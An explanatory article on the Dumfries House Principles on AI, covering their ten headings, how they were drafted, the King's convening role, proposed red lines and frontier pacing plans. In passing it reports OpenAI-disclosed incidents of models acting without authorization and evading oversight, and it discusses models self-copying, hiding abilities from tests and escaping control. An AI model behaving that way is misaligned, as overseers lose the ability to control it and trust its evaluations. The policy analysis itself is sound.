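# The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence

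## What was published at Buckingham Palace

The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence are ten short statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published them on 4 December 2026. King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace the same day for the people who had worked on them. The Ditchley Foundation wrote in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that their purpose is to foster a "human-centred approach" to the technology. In a human-centred approach, people build and use AI to serve people, and people are answerable for what it does.

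Dumfries House is a stately home in Ayrshire, Scotland. D'Cruz explains in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (2026), a notice on the house's website, that it is the headquarters of The King's Foundation, of which King Charles is Royal Founding President. The King met AI leaders there in September 2026, and the Principles take their name from that meeting. The Ditchley Foundation, which brings together American and European leaders to discuss difficult international problems, ran the confidential talks that followed. Participants included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build many of the most capable AI models; Nvidia, which designs the chips that run them; and Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the world's cloud computing. People from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy also contributed.

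The Principles are a voluntary public commitment that no law requires and no body can enforce. They carry no penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking whether companies keep to them, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). They also have no list of signatories, as Faisal noted in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026). The Times nicknamed them "Machina Carta" after Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the power of the English king. The comparison overstates the Principles' force, because Magna Carta was a settlement with real consequences for its parties, while the Dumfries House text is closer to a code of values that AI companies helped to write.

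AI risk was already a leading public issue when the Principles appeared. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them, as The Straits Times reported in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Burnham wants to use the UK's coming presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to negotiate an international agreement. Pope Leo had also spoken about the risks, as had people who build the technology. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that researchers needed time to get the science right and that the window for doing so was "only getting shorter", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). He called for at least ten times more resources and talent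 in safety and security research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed to recent cyber-attacks and to warnings that AI could soon undermine the encryption that protects data online. The worry was therefore no longer only about distant possibilities, though it still included them. At the September meeting the King had warned of "existential dangers", as Stan reported in *We will not lose control of our destiny* (2026).

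Two terms from that debate matter for reading the Principles. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so a rule for frontier AI covers a changing set of systems. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or will survive but permanently lose the ability to shape its future.

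### The ten headline principles

Ditchley's announcement summarizes the Principles and links to the document. Thesis9 lists the ten headings, which it says are in their published form. The table follows that list but paraphrases the end of the last heading. It also gives each heading's main verb and the kind of statement the heading makes.

| Headline principle | Main verb | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
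| AI is an essential engine of human progress | is | Assertion |
| Prudence at the frontier is common sense | is | Assertion |
| AI must serve human beings and the environment | must | Requirement |
| Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable | carries, should | Assertion joined to a recommendation |
| Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate | must | Requirement for a limited class of cases |
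| The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital | apply | Statement of scope |
| AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design | should | Recommendation |
| The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly | should | Recommendation |
| AI can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity | can and should | Claim about ability joined to a recommendation |
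| AI can and should expand the benefits of education for young and disadvantaged people | can and should | Claim about ability joined to a recommendation |

Thesis9 is a small outlet, but larger ones support its wording. The Reuters report in The Straits Times has the same phrases about the engine of progress, prudence at the frontier and safety by design, and the Associated Press report on ABC News quotes the phrase about work and human dignity. The order of the principles is less certain. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists service to people and the environment before prudence at the frontier, as does Ditchley's summary, so the headings here have no numbers.

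Each of these ten sentences is a heading for a set of more specific points labelled "practical implications", according to Thesis9, which cites the news site Politico. These points matter because most of the headings are so broad that few people would object to them. For example, one practical implication under the heading on human accountability is that people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security.

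Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients receive a scarce treatment. It could claim to satisfy the heading alone by naming a manager who answers for the system's mistakes, but a patient might never meet that manager and might learn of a mistake too late to do anything about it. The practical implication adds a way for the patient to bring the decision before a person. An outsider can also check whether the hospital has such an appeal route.

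Some of the reported content does not obviously match any of the headings. ABC News quotes "potential existential risks" from the guidelines, in a passage about developers' duty to deal with the unintended consequences of their technology. No heading contains those words, so they presumably come from the fuller text. The same is probably true of the reported passages on protecting children and vulnerable adults from manipulation and on local opposition to data centres. The headings leave out the Principles' most specific claims and their only direct mention of existential risk, which had brought much of the attention to the subject.

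### "Must", "should" and "can"

Only two headings contain the word "must", the one on serving human beings and the environment and the one on human accountability where stakes are ultimate. Technical standards often use "must" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation that someone may set aside for a good reason. Ditchley's announcement doesn't define the two words, and because the text is voluntary, nobody enforces even a "must". The wording still affects what a company would have to argue if a critic accused it of falling short.

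A developer that keeps secret how it tested a new model could accept the heading that AI should be transparent by design, but claim a good reason for an exception, perhaps that the details would help criminals. The two headings that say "must" leave less room for exceptions. A company accused of breaching one of them would be more likely to deny the breach, arguing that its product does serve people or that the stakes were high but not ultimate. The dispute would then be about the meaning of "serve" and "ultimate", and neither word has an obvious boundary.

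Accountability comes up under two headings. The heading on power uses "should" and doesn't limit the cases it covers, while the heading on ultimate stakes uses "must" and applies only to those stakes. Together, they seem to allow excuses for gaps in accountability in ordinary uses of AI, but none when the stakes are ultimate. Much therefore depends on who decides which decisions have ultimate stakes.

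"Can and should" combines a recommendation with a claim about what AI is able to do, and evidence could count against that claim. If AI turned out to remove more fulfilling work than it created, whatever employers and governments did, the claim would be false and the recommendation would be impossible to follow. The headings that only assert something have a different weakness, because a company could agree that prudence at the frontier is common sense and still disagree with others about how much prudence that means. Ditchley's announcement used firmer language than the heading, listing the "need" for prudence alongside the need for AI to serve people and for human accountability.

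None of the ten headings identifies who has to act. Their grammatical subject is usually AI itself, and otherwise an abstraction such as power, prudence or accountability. "AI must serve human beings" could place a duty on the company that trains a model, the business that builds a product on it, the official who buys the product or the government that regulates all of them. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the Principles but drew attention to this gap, saying that putting them into practice means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design through use to decommissioning. The practical implications may partly settle who has to act, since ABC News describes the passage on unintended consequences as concerning developers in particular.

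Small changes of wording in press reports can make the Principles sound stronger than they are. In the Associated Press version on ABC News, AI "must" be safe, honest and transparent, where the listed heading has "should". That version also has humans always in control of the technology "because" the stakes are ultimate, while the listed heading is about accountability and applies "where" the stakes are ultimate. Changing "where" to "because" extends the rule from some uses of AI to all of them.

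Accountability and control differ even more. Human accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision, while human control means that people can direct or stop the system. The director of a trading firm can be accountable for losses that an automated system ran up in a few milliseconds, although nobody could have intervened in time. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with national governments, went further than the heading when he welcomed the Principles, saying that developers must ensure "that people are always in control".

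It is possible to read too much into single words. People from rival companies, governments and universities worked on this text in private, and the King acknowledged robust debate and some disagreement. A "should" may be a compromise between participants who wanted "must" and participants who wanted nothing, or it may just have sounded better. The practical implications could also change the balance between "must" and "should". For instance, the reported point about appeals sits under one of the two "must" headings but itself uses "should", at least in Thesis9's paraphrase.

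### Stated aims and limits

The Ditchley Foundation describes the Principles as resting on a common understanding that a better future depends on developing technology responsibly and that humanity should remain the author of its own story. It hopes they will build trust in AI by making clear what the technology could do and what responsibilities come with it. It also offers them as values and limits against which people can judge their choices when AI raises new dilemmas. On this account, the Principles are mainly an aid to judgement. They could help a board deciding whether to release a product, or a minister deciding whether to buy one, work out which questions to ask, but they would not settle the decision.

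The Foundation says it did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system. The headings do not specify which organisations are covered, what they must do and by when, who inspects them, or what happens to those that fail, all of which a regulatory system would have to specify. Some participants regard this as a merit. Hassabis, for example, valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by. Any binding rules will have to come from governments and parliaments, and Burnham's G20 plan is a separate effort.

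Ditchley also accepts that the Principles leave some deep questions unanswered. One is how people would see themselves if advanced intelligence no longer came only from humans. Another is what AI will eventually become, which includes whether it will remain a tool or turn into something more independent, perhaps even conscious. Hassabis argued at the launch that developers should build AI as a tool that helps science and humanity advance, not as a conscious or fully autonomous entity that answers to nobody. Ditchley leaves the question open. However, the heading that AI must serve human beings and the environment leans towards treating AI as a tool, because it gives AI a serving role without any exception for what AI might become.

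## How the principles were drafted

The Principles took eleven weeks to write. The work started at a private summit at Dumfries House on 17 September 2026, continued in confidential discussions through the autumn and ended with publication on 4 December. The King's remarks at both events are public, but very little is public about the discussions in between.

### The summit at Dumfries House

Before anyone had announced the summit, two people familiar with the plans described them anonymously to Politico, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. One of them named three guests: Hassabis; Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. A royal official confirmed that the King would bring people together but said he would not offer his own views. He wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage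 debate".

About 30 executives, policymakers and researchers took part, Stan reported. ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) lists Huang, Hassabis, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2026) also lists the Pope's adviser and representatives of Anthropic. The companies sent people of different rank. A chief executive such as Huang can commit to changing how a company works during the meeting, while a finance chief would usually have to take a proposal back to the company first.

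At the time, the AI industry was debating how fast it should move. Earlier that month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that unchecked development of superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay arguing that the industry should deliberately slow down and that companies and countries should plan the slowdown together. *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. The day before the summit, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, such as acting without authorization and evading oversight.

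The King opened the meeting by calling the substance and pace of AI's development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He praised what AI was already doing for medicine and the life sciences, but said its creators were warning of "darker capacities", perhaps even to take life. He thought it urgent to consider the "existential dangers" of such technologies "falling into the wrong hands". Surely, he asked, "we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?"

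In that passage the King was talking about people misusing AI to do catastrophic things. Coxon and others also worry that an AI system could escape human control altogether, even if nobody meant any harm. The King came closer to this second danger when he told the executives that people were anxiously seeking reassurance "that we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls". The two dangers need different controls. A developer can reduce misuse by restricting who has access to a dangerous model, but this does little good if the model does not follow its developer's instructions.

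He asked the participants to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI, and how to "build international cooperation and consensus". According to the Ditchley Foundation, the King had brought the group together to consider whether a set of principles "could be collectively championed". Their host had therefore suggested a set of principles from the start, though the participants could shape what it covered. Without that suggestion, the group might have chosen something else, such as a shared programme for testing dangerous models.

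Huang, who had criticized the call for a slowdown, spoke after the King. He said each company was responsible for developing its technology safely and testing it before release. If a product was not safe enough, he said, "we should hold it back and keep engineering". Friar called for joint work on safety. Hassabis said artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, was a few years away. None of the executives publicly committed their companies to any change, according to Stan.

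Gioino concluded that the split over a slowdown left no clear way to reach the consensus the King had called for. The participants later agreed on a text to publish together, but none of its ten headings mentions slowing down, so the agreement doesn't show that either side changed its position.

### The Ditchley Foundation

The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the discussions, is independent of both the royal household and the government. Sir David Wills founded it in 1958 to improve understanding between Britain and the United States, and it is named after Ditchley Park, its country house in Oxfordshire. James Arroyo is its director. The Foundation describes its mission as sustaining "peace, freedom and the rule of law", and it depends on money from philanthropists, foundations and other organisations. Its announcement of the Principles gives no information on who paid for the project or whether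 any of the participating companies are donors.

Ditchley usually holds small private meetings under a confidentiality rule. The Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025) describes one such meeting, at which national security and technology leaders, mostly from the US and Europe, spent three days discussing what AI would mean for their work. Under the "Ditchley Rule", set out in the meeting's programme, participants attend in a personal capacity, "not as spokespeople for any country or institution". They may later use the substance of what they hear, but must never reveal to an outsider who said it. The rule also covers conversations outside the formal sessions.

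AI has been part of the Ditchley Foundation's programme for a decade. In 2023 the Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley, held a discussion between leading AI researchers and Chinese participants ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies met to discuss the risks of frontier AI. In October 2025 the Foundation's director, James Arroyo, discussed ethical product design with the AI entrepreneur William Tunstall-Pedoe at a conference in Oxford, according to the Foundation's *Ditchley Director James Arroyo speaks at OxGen AI Summit 2025* (2025).

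This experience prepared Ditchley to get rivals to talk frankly. It is less relevant to judging the quality of a company's safety tests, which takes technical staff and access to the company's models. The 2026 project may also have lacked the Chinese participation that the 2023 talks had. None of the six companies that Ditchley has named as contributing to the Principles is Chinese, although Chinese developers are the main competitors of the American ones. A promise of prudence would do little to reassure an American company worried about falling behind if its Chinese rivals had no part in it.

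### Who wrote the text

Published accounts agree that the autumn discussions were confidential, but differ on who wrote the Principles. In its announcement, Ditchley says the Principles "evolved through further confidential discussions" that it facilitated. According to Constantin, Ditchley developed the text in talks with participants. ABC News describes discussions between the participants themselves, and The Straits Times reports that the guidelines were "developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others".

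These descriptions fit at least two processes. Ditchley's staff may have written drafts and sent them round for comment, or the participants may have negotiated the wording while Ditchley chaired. Whoever writes the first draft has a good deal of influence, because it settles which subjects the text covers and everyone else has to argue for changes. If a company's policy team wrote the first version of the heading on transparency, for example, outsiders would want to know that when judging why it says "should" instead of "must". Ditchley has not named a drafter in its announcement.

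The announcement also leaves out how many meetings took place, who attended each one and who approved the final version. Microsoft and Amazon are on Ditchley's December list of contributors, but reports of the September summit don't name them. They may have joined during the autumn, or their representatives may have been at Dumfries House without reporters mentioning it. Ditchley names six companies but describes the contributors from outside the industry only by sector, so readers can't tell whether the companies' critics were in the discussions, or how many people spoke for the workers and patients whom the Principles are supposed to protect.

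The King acknowledged robust debate and some disagreement, but the participants haven't published their objections or earlier drafts. Some of the disagreement may have been about a slowdown. Amodei wanted companies and countries to coordinate, while Huang wanted each company to decide for itself. Both could accept a sentence calling prudence at the frontier common sense, which may explain why the heading is so general. But the participants might also have settled on a general statement without anyone proposing a stronger one.

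In July, Hassabis had called for a global standards organisation for AI, based in the US, and The Next Web suggested that a private gathering with no votes was a good place to test the idea. However, none of the headings mentions a new institution. Hassabis may never have raised the idea there, or others may have rejected it. Knowing which happened would help a government judge whether the industry would support such a body.

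### The reception at Buckingham Palace

Hassabis and Burnham were among the King's guests at the reception on 4 December. According to Ditchley, attendees included people from all six named companies and from "other major technology companies" that it doesn't identify.

It is harder to establish who was absent. Meta and xAI are not on Ditchley's list, but they could be among the unnamed companies. Nvidia had people at the Palace, though The Straits Times mentions Huang only as a guest at the September summit. Absence from the reception would also be weak evidence of disagreement with the Principles, since an executive might miss it for many reasons. With no list of signatories, the guest list is the nearest thing to a public record of support, but it is a poor substitute because a guest could attend without endorsing any particular sentence of the Principles.

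In his speech the King said that responsible development had become an "even more acute" issue since September. He said the Principles reflected an understanding that technological progress and human values "are not opposing forces". He also said they placed obligations on everyone: "The decisions will remain ours; the consequences will remain ours". He hoped that the relationships formed during the work would continue and lead to "more rapid and practical implementation", because there was "little time to lose".

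At Dumfries House in September, the King asked for reassurance that people would keep control of their destiny. At the Palace in December he was more hopeful, saying that the future would remain "ours to shape". A voluntary text can't guarantee this, so his remark makes more sense as a statement of what he wants, or as a reminder that people can't blame a machine for their choices.

### Harmony with nature

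Both speeches drew on an idea the King calls "harmony", a balance between modern society and the natural world in which people "are a part of nature, not apart from it". Dumfries House is a base for work on this idea and regularly hosts meetings about nature and sustainability. ABC News reported that the King applied the idea to AI at the September summit, saying that people should never judge an innovation in isolation from the "wider systems" everyone relies on.

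A developer choosing a site for a data centre would normally compare the price of land, electricity and network connections. Someone who took the King's view would also ask how a building that needed a lot of water for cooling would affect the local river and the people and wildlife that depend on it. A faster or cheaper AI model would not automatically be an improvement if it harmed the systems around it.

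This thinking is clearest in the Principles' requirement that AI serve "human beings and the environment", which appears in one of only two headings that use "must". In the King's Foundation's notice, D'Cruz writes that the Principles also recognise the importance of "the wisdom of the natural world" and of knowledge that already exists across communities and cultures.

The King's interest probably helped give the environment this prominence, but other participants also had reasons to want it. The Royal Academy of Engineering, whose president welcomed the text, published a guide to sustainable AI in the same week. The December speech also used "harmony" in a second sense, to mean agreement between technological progress and human values. The two senses can conflict. People might decide that a new medicine was worth a large amount of electricity, and "harmony" provides no way to decide how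 much environmental damage a human benefit justifies.

### What the King can and cannot do

The King contributed convening power, the ability to bring people together because of who invites them, without authority over what they decide. Arroyo said the gathering would not have been possible without it. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press, in a report that ABC News carried, that technology leaders come for the "cachet" of an invitation to Buckingham Palace and because Britain is an early pioneer of AI that isn't competing with the US and China for leadership. Many guests would see a meeting called by the American or Chinese president as part of that competition.

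The King had also been building these relationships for some time. In a 2023 video message to the Bletchley summit, he compared the rise of powerful AI to the discovery of electricity and the harnessing of fire, the Gibraltar Chronicle reported. Huang and Altman were guests at his Windsor Castle banquet for President Trump in September 2025. That November he presented awards to Huang and other figures in AI, and gave Huang a copy of the Bletchley address. During a state visit to the US in April 2026, he met Huang again, along with Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Tim Cook of Apple and other technology leaders. According to Hiru News' *King Charles meets with US tech leaders*, they discussed how hard it is for companies that grow out of university research to find funding.

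A British monarch's main power in a matter like this is the power to bring people together. Ministers make policy and answer to Parliament for it. By convention, an unwritten constitutional rule that courts do not enforce, the monarch acts on ministers' advice and stays out of political disputes. A king who campaigned for a particular AI law would be using an unelected position to influence a decision that belongs to elected politicians, and would make it harder for the law's opponents to work with him afterwards.

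The September speech tested that convention a little. The royal official had said the King would not offer his own views, yet the King called the pace of AI's development deeply concerning while the industry was arguing about whether to slow down. But his reported remarks didn't endorse Amodei's proposal, a law or any other particular policy. He named no country or company, and he put his main point about control as a question. Trump had dismissed a slowdown, so the King's endorsement of one would have been awkward for British ministers dealing with Washington.

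In December the King went further and urged people to put a specific text into practice. This was easier because the Principles are a voluntary statement of values, which leaves Parliament's choices open. The prime minister was at the reception, and if the Principles had called for a licensing law for AI developers, the King could hardly have launched them without taking sides in a political debate. His involvement may have helped to attract the participants while limiting what they could propose. Ditchley hasn't given this as its reason for avoiding regulation, and the companies may have preferred a voluntary text anyway.

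The King's meeting was useful for getting senior people from rival companies to discuss the same questions, but it could not fund research, sign a treaty or propose a law, as a government can. The Next Web overstated its role when it argued before the summit that the meeting looked like "the channel that still functions". It pointed to the suspension of a technology deal between Britain and the US over trade disagreements. Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's plan for AI, had also just left the chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, after taking a job at Anthropic. These were real setbacks, but Britain still had its AI Security Institute, a government research organisation with a good reputation for studying the risks of advanced models.

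### The case for and against private drafting

Competitors have good reasons to speak more freely in private. Suppose a researcher at one company believes that its safety tests would miss a model that was hiding its abilities. Saying so in public could damage the company's reputation, help a rival win customers and perhaps get the researcher fired. In a confidential meeting, the researcher could describe the problem, and people from other companies could admit that they had it too. The group would then have a better basis for writing a principle about testing.

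Privacy also makes it easier for people to change their minds. An executive who has publicly opposed a safety measure may be embarrassed to accept it a month later. In private, the executive can concede the point without the press reporting a reversal. A text drafted this way might be stronger than one that every participant had to defend in public line by line.

The same protection can also produce a weaker text, because a company could ask for a demanding sentence to be removed without facing public criticism. The Next Web wrote that whether the summit amounted to convening or lobbying would depend on what people said there, and that outsiders would be unable to tell. The companies had an interest in the wording because they may one day face laws on the same subjects, and lawmakers may borrow language from a text the industry already supports. An open consultation would have shown which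 companies asked for which changes, though it might also have produced more prepared statements and fewer admissions.

The participants may have worked under the Ditchley Rule, as they do at the Foundation's conferences, but Ditchley describes the autumn discussions only as confidential, so the exact terms are unclear. Under the rule, someone from OpenAI or Nvidia would have spoken as an individual and could have agreed to a sentence without committing their employer to it. Agreement would then have been easier to reach, but it wouldn't show whether a company accepts the Principles. That would take a separate statement from the company. George Osborne's welcome on behalf of OpenAI comes close to such a statement, but welcoming the Principles is weaker than committing to follow them.

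Under the Ditchley Rule, participants may use the substance of what they heard but may not reveal who said it. After its 2025 conference on national security, Ditchley published an account of the discussion that named no speakers but reported near-unanimous agreement that AI would be transformative. Its December announcement contains no such account of how the Principles were drafted, but Ditchley could publish one that lists the proposals the group considered and rejected, with the main arguments on each side.

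## Progress and prudence at the frontier

Two of the ten headline principles concern how fast AI should advance. One is that AI is an essential engine of human progress, and the other is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. George Osborne combined the two when he welcomed the text for OpenAI. According to the Ditchley Foundation, he said that AI could speed up scientific and medical breakthroughs, drive economic growth and strengthen national security, but that developers had to ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress". Osborne thus puts safety first, and progress has to wait if safety research falls behind. The headings don't specify whether progress or prudence should give way when the two conflict.

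The word "essential" makes the first heading stronger than it looks. People made a great deal of progress without AI, so the claim is presumably about the future, perhaps that researchers will need AI to cure diseases they can't yet cure. If that is right, restricting AI would hold back progress, and a government considering a restriction should take that into account. A developer that took the heading seriously would also have a reason to work on problems such as drug discovery even when other products earned more.

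Prudence means taking care in proportion to what could go wrong. This is harder at the frontier because developers have few past accidents to learn from. An aircraft manufacturer can study decades of crashes, but a new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier system had. In 2023 the UK government described a process in which developers would assess a model's risks thoroughly, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards were not in place. Setting the thresholds in advance matters because a company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to decide that its risks are acceptable.

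### When a useful model may not be safe

Suppose a company's new model is far better than its predecessor at designing drugs, and early results suggest it could shorten the search for a cancer treatment. The same knowledge of biology might help someone make a virus more dangerous. The company's testers have had three weeks with the model and can't yet tell whether its safeguards work. The company has a reason to release the model under the heading on progress and a reason to wait under the heading on prudence.

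The company has options between these two. It could give access only to cancer researchers whose identities it has checked, run the model on its own computers and keep a record of every request. Patients would get much of the benefit, and criminals would find the model harder to misuse. But restricted access would protect less against a model that did not follow instructions. Such a model could do damage while working for honest researchers or helping the company's engineers build its successor.

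Much depends on whether the company must show that the model is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous. Showing that it is safe may take a long time, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that none exists. Critics would need access that only the company can give them. Jensen Huang promised in September to hold back any product that was not safe enough, which leaves the company to judge its own work. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* goes a little further. Under those principles, developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether they make weapons easier to obtain, and support stronger oversight as the risks increase. The drug-designing model would then get more outside scrutiny than a model that only improved at writing advertisements.

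### "Potential existential risks"

The headline of the Associated Press report on ABC News refers to principles "to head off 'existential risks' of AI", but the report describes something narrower. According to the report, the guidelines recognise AI's power to transform the world but say developers must address its unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". The report quotes only those last three words, so "must address" may be the reporter's phrase.

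Heading off a risk means preventing it, but a company could claim to have addressed a risk by funding research on it, publishing a safety plan or deciding not to train a dangerous model. These steps differ enormously in how much safer they make people. The headline also presents one item in the document as the purpose of the whole. Ditchley's announcement doesn't mention existential risk, and several of the headings, such as those on work and education, have little to do with human extinction.

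The passage still has some value because people from the leading AI companies contributed to a text that treats existential risk as a matter for developers. Those companies would find it awkward to dismiss the subject later as science fiction. The word "potential" adds little, since any risk is only a possibility, but it may have been included to accommodate participants who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

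"Unintended consequences" could cover both main dangers. A terrorist who used AI to start a pandemic would intend the harm, but the AI's developer would not. Losing control of an AI system would also be unintended, and that danger is closer to Andy Burnham's warning of a tipping point.

### The reported red lines

Journalists have also reported that the document contains red lines that rule out some capabilities or uses of AI altogether, including biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems. The red lines do not appear in the headings or in Ditchley's announcement, so it is unclear how firmly the document rules these things out. If the reports are right, the red lines are the most concrete part of the Principles' approach to prudence.

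A red line is usable only if people have defined what it forbids, can test whether a model has crossed it, have agreed which test result counts as crossing it, and have given somebody the authority to act. This takes a lot of work. With biological weapons, for example, almost any model that knows biology could help an attacker slightly, if only by explaining a textbook. The definition has to separate that from more dangerous help, such as working out why an attempt to grow a pathogen failed.

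For the test, researchers could give two groups of people with no laboratory training a harmless task that needs similar skills, and let only one group use the model. If 5% of people succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, the model has made success four times as likely. Whether that increase is too large depends on a threshold the researchers should have set before they saw the results. Somebody must then have the power to stop the release, and an executive whose bonus depends on the launch would be a poor choice.

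The line on self-copying needs the words "without permission" because engineers routinely copy models to run them on more machines. The danger is that a model will move itself to a computer its developer does not control and keep running there. A rule against doing this would be clear, but once a model had broken it, people might be unable to switch the model off. A rule against being able to do it would give earlier warning, but might also forbid models that are merely good at managing computer networks. Testers would have to decide whether to measure the behaviour or the ability, and a model that detected it was being tested might behave differently.

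Attackers and defenders of critical systems such as power grids and hospitals need the same skill. A model that can find a flaw in a power station's software can help a criminal exploit it or help the owner repair it. Banning models with this skill would therefore weaken defence as well. Banning only their use in attacks avoids this problem, but it works only if someone can detect attacks and trace them to the people responsible.

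### Why red lines may need international agreement

Journalists have reported that the document says these red lines need international agreement. Without it, a country that forbids its developers to build a certain kind of model loses business to countries that allow it, and is still exposed to the danger because pandemics and cyber-attacks can cross borders.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, made the same argument. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers. It urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its examples included all three subjects reported from the Dumfries House document, along with others such as mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear weapons. None of the ten Dumfries House headings sets governments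 a deadline, but the Principles came out of talks that included the companies that would have to obey such rules.

The Call's deadline is less than four weeks after the Principles' publication. Burnham hopes leaders will ratify his proposed agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but he has warned that waiting until then would be too slow, according to Thesis9, citing Politico. The details are also unfinished. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door sessions in which experts built on the Call by looking for diplomatic routes to "measurable and enforceable" thresholds. Diplomats need much longer to agree on which test result would prove that a model helps terrorists build weapons than to agree that AI must not do so.

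Governments could start from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range of threats, including those that AI makes possible. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, is much more pessimistic and describes calls for an international agreement on this use of AI as "disconnected from reality".

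The convention's history gives Lewis some support. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. An AI agreement without inspections could fail in the same way. However, training a frontier model takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a small laboratory. This would help inspectors find the developers of the most capable models, but not a terrorist using a model already available to download.

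### Proposals to pace development

Several proposals from 2026 are more specific about prudence than the heading is. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does the research that produces stronger AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, the time for testing shrinks as the models become more dangerous. The employees asked for the means to slow down, a smaller request than asking everyone to slow down immediately. The tools might include a way to check how much computing power a rival was using without seeing its trade secrets.

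Dario Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his proposed law, frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, and a government could block a risky training run. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

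The wait addresses a danger that restrictions on release would miss. If the company used its drug-designing model to help build a successor as soon as training finished, an undiscovered fault, such as a tendency to write code with subtle security weaknesses, could affect the successor too. Waiting two or three months would give testers a chance to find the fault first, and the company could keep using its older model in the meantime. The wait applies only to work on a successor, so it would not by itself stop cancer researchers from using the new model.

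Amodei's plan has most of what a usable red line needs, including outside testers and a government able to act. Its weakest part is the threshold, because "much stronger" is vague. A company might make five modest improvements, none large enough to trigger the wait, and end up with a model far stronger than the one it started with. Measuring each model against the last one to complete a full wait would prevent this.

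David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves. The worry is real, since a large developer can afford resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. Support for regulation also extends beyond the developers. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote to Congress that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible but felt differently about AI, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Gates proposed a standalone AI regulator.

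### The cryptographic weaknesses

The day after the Principles appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a practical example of prudence. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before the public, did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attack by future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

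Governments took the discovery seriously. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, though it too saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

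Security researchers often warn the people responsible for a system before publishing a flaw in it, to give them time to repair it. This case is harder because a common algorithm may be built into millions of devices, and no single company can repair them all. Keeping the methods secret gives the owners of those devices time to replace the algorithm. The drawback is that a bank that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which of its systems to replace first, and independent experts can't check how serious the weaknesses are.

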